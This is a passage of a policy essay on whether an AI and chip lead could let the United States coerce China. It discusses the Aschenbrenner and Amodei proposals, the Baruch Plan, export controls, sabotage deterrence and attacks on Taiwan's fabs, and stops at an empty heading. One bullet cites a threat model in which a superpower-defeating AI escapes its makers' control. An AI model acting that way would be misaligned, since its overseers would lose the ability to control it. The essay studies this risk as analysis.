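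Economic power alone seems much less effective against states with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet can't make it give way on the issues it cares about most. Sytsma counted a gap a tenth that size as an extreme economic advantage. North Korea also has China's support and artillery within range of Seoul, so its nuclear weapons are only part of the explanation. But China and Russia have far larger nuclear arsenals than North Korea, and much else to bargain with.

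### How much is a lead of a few months worth?

Most of the striking comparisons are between future AI and today's armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the leader would face rivals whose AI had improved too. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one still at level 15, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat one at level 29. The leader might need to be many levels ahead, and rivals can narrow its lead by stealing its models or training their own on its models' answers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would reliably stop theft by the most capable states.

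The number of levels in a six-month lead depends on the pace of progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Amadori and colleagues cited METR's early estimate that this length doubled every seven months. At that pace, a model six months ahead can do tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival's. At the newer pace, a doubling about every 3.6 months, it can do tasks 3.2 times as long. If the leader's model can then do 27-hour tasks, the longest METR reported for a public model, the model of a rival six months behind can do tasks of about eight and a half hours.

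A six-month lead is therefore worth more when AI improves faster. It is also worth more if the leader's own AI does much of the research behind the improvement. In Kokotajlo's comparison, such AI is closer to a better engine in one car than to a wind that pushes both cars, at least while the leader keeps its best models to itself. If rivals have models nearly as good, their research will speed up nearly as much.

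A rival six months behind will reach the leader's present level in six months if it keeps pace, however fast both sides are improving. Faster progress widens the gap in capability but doesn't give the leader more time to use it. Six months might be enough to find a serious weakness in a rival's computer networks, but Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and so would the fabs to make more chips. The leader would have to stay ahead for all that time, or its AI would have to make construction much faster too.

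### Which conditions have to hold together?

To dominate a rival with nuclear weapons, a leader in AI and chips would need all of these to be true:

- Its AI gets far enough ahead to matter against the rival's latest AI, and theft, copying and independent discovery don't close the gap first.
- It has the chips, energy and factories to turn that lead into weapons while the lead lasts. If it relies on economic growth, its bloc also needs more than half of world output, and its companies have to give up valuable sales abroad.
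- Other countries fail to pool their resources, or do so too late.
- It can destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons, and its government trusts a plan that nobody can test.
- The rival doesn't adapt or attack before the leader is ready.

If each of these conditions had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. The 70 percent is invented, and someone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly might put several of the chances above 90 percent. A leader would not need the fourth condition to dominate a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, and a much smaller lead might be enough.

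## Who has proposed such an offer, and what happened when similar pressure was tried?

A leader that couldn't dominate its rivals could still press them for concessions, as long as the rivals expected to be worse off if they refused. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei have each proposed a way for the United States and its allies to do this with AI. Nobody has tried either plan in full. The closest historical test came between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A more recent test is the American effort since 2022 to keep advanced chips from China.

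### Aschenbrenner's deal

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence well before anyone else, perhaps by two years. Once it was clear that they would win, the United States would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they will know they can't win, so "their only option is to come to the table".

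He doesn't say what would happen to a country that refused. But he expects the leading country to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, so a government that turned down the deal would face a far stronger United States with no promise of being left alone. This makes the offer coercive, even though its benefits are real.

Aschenbrenner favors winning the AI race before negotiating because he thinks an early treaty would collapse. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a country could win outright by breaking a treaty, and each side would expect the other to break it.

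He also wants a long lead for safety. The United States might need to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its AI. If its rival kept going during that time, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, while a two-month lead would leave the United States four months behind.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner didn't think the United States was on course for such a lead. He warned that China could easily steal the best algorithms from American companies. China could also build power stations much faster. In a decade, it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. If China stayed close, it would have no reason to believe it had lost, and the United States would have much less to bargain with.

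### Amodei's entente

Amodei made a similar proposal, which he called the "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to become militarily superior (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for their support. This would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off taking the same bargain than competing with a stronger bloc. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, where he attributes the name to both Amodei and RAND.

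Aschenbrenner would make China an offer near the end of the race. Amodei would start with friendly countries and then extend the offer to others, so the pressure on China would grow as more joined. Amodei's approach would also make it easier for a bloc to reach the majority of world output that Davidson thinks it needs to outgrow everyone else.

Amodei gave more detail in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would agree on safety rules, help one another approve new medicines and defend one another with AI. Amodei wants to make membership as attractive as possible, "and the costs of remaining outside it clear". Ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it didn't, the coalition would be better able to contain the regimes that stayed out.

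Members would also have to give up AI-powered repression. Amodei applies a similar rule to democracies. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the central demand of his January 2026 essay was that they use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The ban on repression would probably make the coalition much less attractive to the Chinese leadership. Aschenbrenner promises to leave China's internal affairs alone, while Amodei would ask its government to change how it controls its people. Amodei also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with the ban.

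Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028, and calls a lead a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms with authoritarian states". It says the United States could use its advantage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since Chinese developers sell cheaper alternatives to its models.

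Anthropic also argues that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that rivalry between the two countries impedes an international framework on AI safety. A long lead might make China more willing to talk, but the measures needed to gain that lead could have the opposite effect.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the essay also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's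 warning about a Chinese lead as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). China clearly didn't treat the essay as an invitation to coordinate, though the exchange came only days before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and governments often say one thing in public and another in negotiations.

A newer proposal, Salib and Simon Goldstein's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), would ask less of China. It assumes that China won't agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. The United States would threaten to throttle trade, but the aim would be a mutual deal to slow AI development.

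| Proposal | Made by | Made to | If the other side accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | United States | China and other adversaries | Non-interference and shared benefits | It faces a far stronger United States with no promises |
| Amodei, 2024 | Coalition of democracies | Most countries first, adversaries last | Shared benefits | Isolation, and a militarily superior bloc |
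| Amodei, 2026 | Coalition of democracies | Any state that meets its standards | Chips, equipment and joint defence | No chips or equipment, and containment |
| Salib and Goldstein, 2026 | United States | China | A mutual deal on the pace of AI | Throttled trade |

Some people who favour pressure would make no offer. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles. They want the United States to deny China as much technology as possible and develop AI as fast as it can. If they are right about cheating, a deal would restrain only the side that kept to it. But their policy gives China nothing to gain by cooperating, so China would have a reason to keep looking for ways around the controls.

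### Could a company set the terms?

AI companies already decide who may use their models, and on what conditions. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies worldwide from using its models if they were majority-owned by entities based in restricted regions such as China, according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025). A barred company would have to change its ownership to gain access.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. With the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Organisations without access had to use weaker tools, even though attackers might soon have a similar model. A company in that position could ask its partners for political concessions, though Anthropic didn't.

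The US government soon showed that it could overrule such a company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes the shutdown of Fable 5 as affecting all users. The shutdown angered businesses and governments and made open-weight models more attractive to them, because anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, where nobody can take them away.

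A company that wanted to dictate terms to China would need the American government's support, or at least its permission, because its offices and many of its data centres are on American territory. A company with superintelligence might be harder to restrain, and Amodei worries about this. He compares the danger to the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state, and doubts that it is safe to entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments.

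### The American nuclear monopoly

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, it was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. During that time, it made the Soviet Union an offer.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. It built on an earlier report whose technical advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspections alone could stop countries from secretly turning peaceful nuclear work into bombs. Baruch therefore proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the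 control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any, and would arrange controls later. In December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which continued to refuse it.

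The plan required the Soviet Union, a very secretive country, to let in foreign inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would know how to make more. The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted in the new authority. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and there is little sign that he ever considered abandoning it.

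The Baruch Plan set out no punishment for refusing to join, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to add one. He thought that only a world government with a monopoly on major weapons could permanently prevent war. In a 1946 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he argued that the West should pressure the Soviet Union to join such a government, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet Union to give in.

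By 1948, Russell was privately willing to accept a war if the Soviet Union did not yield, although he expected its armies to overrun western Europe. He later denied having supported threats of war, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. He said he had hoped the Russians would yield, but that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have their bluff called.

Russell's argument was strongest if a nuclear war was very likely once both sides had bombs, because a war fought earlier might then have killed fewer people. Both sides have now had bombs for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. They may have been lucky, as Aschenbrenner believes, but an ultimatum in 1948 could have started a terrible war to prevent one that has not happened.

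Truman never issued such an ultimatum, partly because the American advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, with few aircraft able to deliver them. In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, and concluded that this alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have advanced through Europe, from which the United States had withdrawn most of its troops.

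Truman also had moral and political reasons for restraint. He saw the bomb as a weapon that killed women and children, and he would have had to explain to Americans why they were attacking a recent ally. His government thought it had more time, too. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August.

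The American monopoly on atomic bombs may have discouraged Stalin from invading western Europe, but it didn't make him do what the United States wanted. In June 1948, he blockaded the western part of Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a signal, though they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air. Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months.

### How similar is a lead in AI?

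As evidence that his approach works, Aschenbrenner writes that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for non-proliferation, backed by American military power. President Dwight Eisenhower did offer such help in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb by 1953. It helped to write the treaty, which let both superpowers keep their weapons. Only countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them. The Baruch Plan is closer to Aschenbrenner's proposal, because the United States offered it to its main rival while still ahead. The Soviet Union rejected it.

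Dodge and Hochberg point out that technology and trained people from the later bargain, Atoms for Peace, sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. A leader that shared the benefits of AI would face the same problem, because a model that can design medicines may also be useful for designing weapons.

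During the war, the United States and Britain also tried to control a chokepoint by buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good ore. The Soviet Union used poorer ore from eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and central Asia, at great expense and with great human suffering. China's chipmakers similarly use older lithography machines to print advanced chips. However, poor ore could still provide all the uranium a bomb needed, whereas a fab without EUV machines falls further behind with each new generation of chips.

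A lead in AI could grow in a way that the nuclear lead could not, because AI can help to improve AI. The leader could also offer its rival much more, since AI has far more peaceful uses than nuclear technology had in 1946. But China already has nuclear weapons, so threatening it with war would be much more dangerous than threatening the Soviet Union was then.

The most useful difference for a leader may be that it has milder ways to apply pressure. The Soviet nuclear programme did not depend on American supplies, so Truman had little to threaten it with except war. China's AI developers want American chips, which the United States can withhold without going to war.

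### Did chip controls slow China's developers?

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making advanced ones. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there, and a year later the government restricted those too. The United States published no terms that China could accept to have the controls lifted, so the controls are better evidence of how much damage a cutoff does than of what China would concede to end one.

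The controls have left China with far fewer chips. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites estimates that, adjusted for performance, American companies would produce at least 20 times as many AI chips as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. Nvidia released its H200 chip in March 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, doesn't expect to match it until late 2027.

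Chinese developers say the shortage has held them back. According to Anthropic, an executive at one large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Rhodium Group reports that the leading developers have repeatedly named a lack of compute as a core constraint. They might stress the shortage to win permission to import chips, but they also have a reason to play it down, because customers and investors don't want to hear that a company is falling behind.

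Even so, in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead in models at only "at least several months". Part of the explanation is that compute grows so quickly. On the trends in training and algorithms that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold a year. If both sides grow at this rate and know the same algorithms, then

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ ln(13.5)

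A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten and a half months behind. The United States would need 13.5 times as much compute as China for a 12-month lead, and about 180 times as much for a 24-month lead. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much, which by this formula means a lead of about 11 months. To reach the upper end of Anthropic's goal, American developers would also have to keep their best algorithms to themselves.

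So far, they have not managed that. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and training their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Chinese developers also get around the controls on hardware. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres full of restricted chips. This was legal when Anthropic's paper came out, because the controls covered selling chips but not renting time on them.

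### How did China adapt?

China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 programme and the national chip investment fund both began years earlier, and argues that they have done little to threaten the American lead. The controls did give Chinese chipmakers a more captive market, since a developer that can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. China has also made progress with lithography, though mostly with older kinds of machine.

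China's government has even turned down chips that its companies wanted. In September 2025, the country's internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. This weakens American leverage, because a threat to cut off chips matters less to a government that is already limiting imports. But Phillips-Robins reports that Alibaba and Tencent were still pressing for access to Nvidia's H200 at the end of that year, and he expected the government to let imports fill the gaps that Huawei couldn't.

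Rhodium Group thinks the controls also encouraged China to compete by concentrating on cheap open-weight models, nearly as good as the best American ones, and getting people to use them widely. The Chinese government's "AI+" plan calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, though Rhodium Group warns that these targets are vague. China has less to lose by rejecting an American offer if most of the value of AI comes from using good models widely, but this strategy won't protect China if the value comes from having the very best model, as Aschenbrenner expects.

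Widespread use also gives China customers abroad. If Indonesia's factories run on Chinese models and robots, Indonesia has less reason to join an American coalition. But Rhodium Group notes that China needs access to foreign markets to benefit from this, so its customers have some leverage too.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has a chokepoint of its own because it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for several of these metals, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production. In September, the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies on its blacklist. In October, China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which would have covered many products made abroad with small amounts of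 Chinese material.

Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended its new rule on subsidiaries, and China paused its new rare-earth restrictions, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). China's threat had worked against a rule introduced only weeks earlier, but the main US controls on AI chips stayed in place.

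The same threat could interfere with an industrial explosion. Robots need motors, and the best small motors need rare-earth magnets, so a leader that planned to overtake the world with robot factories would need either Chinese magnets or new mines and refineries outside China. Rhodium Group thinks China has enough control over materials, magnets and batteries to throttle American production of robots and other AI devices.

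Rhodium Group recommends that the United States and its allies combine their markets so that producers outside China have enough customers to justify investing. It also stresses how much the United States depends on other countries, and assesses that only China has a credible path to making nearly everything in the AI supply chain by itself. China still lacks some of the most important parts, but the United States would lack many more if it lost its allies.

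### The loosening of chip sales

*A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China if they gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December, Trump announced that companies could sell more powerful chips, including the H200, in exchange for 25 percent. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases of some of these chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes.

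Amodei compared the policy to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview reported by Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) describes it as a sign that the United States had become afraid of trade disruption. The timing only partly supports this interpretation. Trump had already secured the rare-earth truce without offering chips, and Phillips-Robins found it hard to see why he would offer them six weeks later for nothing in return. The administration also hoped that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei and deprive it of money for research.

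The Institute for Progress, an American research group, estimated that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year if it could. Those purchases would reduce the American advantage in installed AI compute from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold. By the lag formula above, the part of the lead that comes from compute would shrink from more than ten months to between less than one month and about seven and a half months.

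Phillips-Robins suggested selling the chips slowly and using each shipment as leverage. An American export licence can specify how many chips it covers and when it expires, and officials can revoke it. The Commerce Department could therefore withhold the next licence until China delivered rare earths or cooperated on trade. This would be a small version of Aschenbrenner's proposed offer, with chips in place of superintelligence.

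The administration had already tried something similar in the Middle East. In May 2025, Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates deals for millions of advanced chips. Six months later, the Commerce Department had approved only 35,000, reportedly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to follow through on investments they had promised. The Emiratis had much less bargaining power than China, with no comparable chip industry or control over rare earths.

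In May 2026, American and Chinese restrictions were still blocking Nvidia's sales to China, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times. The change in policy also made it harder for the United States to ask allies for help. It had spent years persuading Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up sales to China for security reasons, and Phillips-Robins expected them to ask why they should keep doing so when Nvidia didn't have to.

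Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues for selling China more chips because, without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail to hold China back while shutting American companies out of the world's largest chip market. But METR's measurements show AI progress speeding up in 2026, which makes it risky to base policy on superintelligence being far away.

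### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026, the United States tightened its export controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by using data centres abroad. BIS (2026) described the rule as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping chips.

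The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The rule also makes it harder for fabs to show that chips from designers without American approval fall outside the controls.

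If the government enforces it well, the rule could hurt Chinese developers much more than another ban on shipments would, because their best models have depended partly on these data centres. It would also give the United States something new to bargain with, since officials could grant a licence for one data centre and refuse it for another. The rule is only a couple of weeks old, and there is no evidence yet of its effect on Chinese models.

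The rule also affects countries that have no dispute with the United States. Because of the risk of smuggling, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although many deliveries to American companies there are exempt. Amodei's coalition would need to attract countries like these. Rhodium Group warns against assuming that governments will readily trade their sovereignty for American technology, and each new licence requirement gives them another reason to look for other suppliers.

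## Would a rival accept the offer or attack first?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make its offer once China can see that it has lost the race. China couldn't stop the American project by then, so accepting might well be its best choice. But China could see this coming years earlier, while it could still act. It might hack American data centres, cut off essential materials or destroy the factories that make American chips. Preventive action of this kind is probably the most serious objection to the strategy, because a leader that plans to offer generous terms in three years would be exposed to it until then.

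### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that great powers would act before a rival finished building superintelligence. They would see it as a threat to their survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. They might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs, then move on to physical attacks on data centres. If every government expects this, none should dare to bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

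Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. They think a country would clearly be right to sabotage a rival that had handed all its AI research over to AI. They want governments to discuss limits like this one in advance, let others check what their data centres are doing, and start with mild sabotage so that the other side has a chance to stop.

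Hendrycks and Khoja also think promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure rivals. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They think other countries could treat the pursuit of total dominance as an act of war. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's offer comes much too late, because China would have felt threatened from the start of the race.

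### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by accepting the assumptions behind the case for racing. In 2024, a US congressional commission had recommended a programme to develop advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman think the case for such a race depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which means the AI would have to improve too fast for others to keep up and be able to overcome nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and care most about their own survival.

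Katzke and Futerman don't argue that these assumptions are true. They argue that anyone who accepts them should expect the race to defeat its own purpose, because it creates three risks:

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is complete. It might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war.
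- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it, and the race would leave less time to make it safe.
- **Concentration of power.** The people who controlled such an AI could dominate their own country too, so an American victory might end the democracy that the project set out to protect.

They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The leader's rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, the leader might keep its project secret, or the rivals might believe they could still win. But a rival won't give in to a coercive offer unless it knows about the project, understands it and thinks it has lost. The leader would therefore have to keep its rivals ignorant or hopeful until the last moment, then suddenly convince them that they were beaten. This might be possible with a lead in software,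 but it would be much harder with a lead in chips, because nobody can hide a dozen new fabs or an order for half of ASML's machines.

The argument is weaker if AI improves extremely fast, since a rival might then have only weeks to notice and attack. If AI improves slowly, the rival has time to attack but also time to catch up, which would make attacking unnecessary. The danger is greatest at speeds in between, when the rival has time to attack but not to catch up. A lead that depends on building fabs could easily fall into that range.

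Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts instead from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In his model, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the model even less stable. The two analyses differ mainly in how attractive winning alone is. Root also finds that cooperation becomes possible once he adds shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control.

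### When is attacking better than accepting?

Suppose a rival values the present balance of power at 100. It values life under the leader's deal at 60 if the leader keeps its promises and at 0 if it doesn't. An attack costs 20 and either preserves the balance or leaves the rival with nothing. The rival should accept if

p × 60 > q × 100 − 20

Here p is the chance that the leader keeps its word and q is the chance that an attack works. If q is 40 percent, attacking is worth 20, so the rival accepts only if it thinks p is above one third. If q is 70 percent, attacking is worth 50 and the threshold rises to five sixths. If q is above 80 percent, the rival does better by attacking even if it trusts the leader completely.

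The chance that an attack works will probably fall as the leader gets stronger. The table shows how this might affect the rival's choice.

| Time | Chance that an attack works | Value of attacking | Trust needed for the rival to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the advantage is complete | 70% | 50 | Above 83% |
| One year before | 40% | 20 | Above 33% |
| When it is complete | 10% | −10 | None |

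Once the leader's advantage is complete, the rival accepts the offer even if it is sure the leader will cheat, because attacking would only add to its losses. But the rival can foresee this position two years earlier, and it should attack then unless it is more than 83 percent sure that the leader will keep its word. The prospect of the offer may therefore provoke a war before the leader makes it.

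Two years ahead, however, the rival can't be certain that the leader will succeed. Suppose the leader's project has a 50 percent chance of failing on its own. The rival would then bear the full losses from an attack that it had only a 50 percent chance of needing, so the trust required for it to wait falls from five sixths to one half.

All these numbers are invented, but a RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, looks at similar factors. According to the AI newsletter Import AI, it considers the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders see conflict as inevitable anyway. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so, the rival has to worry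 that the leader will attack first, which gives it less reason to trust the leader's offer.

A rival's choice depends on what its government believes, which may be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller advises a country in the lead not to oversell the military potential of AI to a nervous rival. To make a coercive offer, the leading country has to do the opposite and persuade its rival that resistance will soon be hopeless. The same belief can make the leading country's own officials more aggressive. *Infinite Potential* by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reports that in exercises about how the US government should respond to advanced AI, participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

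### Chip plants as targets

In *TSMC Risk*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in January 2026, Ben Thompson argued that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would become "taking TSMC off of the board". China could destroy TSMC's fabs with missiles, without invading Taiwan.

Thompson had explained his reasoning more fully a year earlier, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He thinks China has left Taiwan alone partly because it needs TSMC's chips, and partly because its position improves every year it waits. Export controls weaken the first reason by forcing China to manage without TSMC. If the United States is also about to develop AI that matters in war, waiting no longer favours China, and moving sooner becomes more prudent.

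Fabs are good targets because they can't move and take years to replace. If an attack destroyed 150 EUV machines, at least half of those that chipmakers had in March 2026, ASML would need more than two years to replace them at its 2026 production rate, even if it sold no machines to anyone else.

ASML's main factory would be an even more valuable target, but it is in the Netherlands, and bombing it would mean war with NATO. Hacking the factory or blocking its supply of essential materials would be much safer for China. Taiwan is within range of China's conventional missiles, and no treaty obliges the United States to fight for it. Attacking Taiwan would still be extremely dangerous, since the United States might fight anyway, but China might think it less likely to start a nuclear war than attacking data centres in Virginia.

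China's gain is less clear, because the leader would keep all the chips already in its data centres. If American developers had 11 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals and got no new chips, while China's compute doubled every year, China would need about three and a half years to catch up. By then TSMC could have built new fabs, and Samsung and Intel would have kept making chips. Destroying the fabs would therefore do most harm to a leader that still needed several more years of chips. If the leader was already using AI to improve its software rapidly on the chips it had, China would have to attack the data centres to stop it.

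Thompson wants the United States to make China depend on Taiwan again by letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and have TSMC make the chips they design, while cutting off the equipment that Chinese fabs need. China would then lose its supply of advanced chips if it attacked, which raises its loss from attacking above 20 in the inequality. But the United States would also give up much of the lead in compute that would make a coercive offer possible.

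The United States could instead try to move chipmaking out of missile range. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, though Thompson noted in January 2026 that they still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Moving the rest would take many years, and China could watch it happen. If China believed it would be permanently behind once the American chip industry was safe from its missiles, it might have another reason to attack before the move was complete.

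The United States could also be a threat to the fabs. Some people have proposed that it plan to destroy them if China invades, to deter an invasion and keep China from capturing them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States can keep China from taking over TSMC without destroying the fabs.

### Japan in 1941

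Mueller gives Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 as an example of a disastrous war started by a desperate country. It is also a warning about using a chokepoint to force a rival to accept terms. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had conquered, including in China. Its oil stocks would have run out within about two years, so its position was getting worse every month. Many of its leaders doubted it could win a long war, but Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

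Unlike Japan, which could hope to capture other oil fields in the Dutch East Indies, China could not expect to get working fabs by bombing Taiwan. China also has nuclear weapons, so it can feel more secure than Japan could, and it has its own growing chip industry. But the Japanese case shows that a cutoff can lead a government to choose a war it will probably lose rather than accept terms it finds humiliating.

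### How likely is China to attack?

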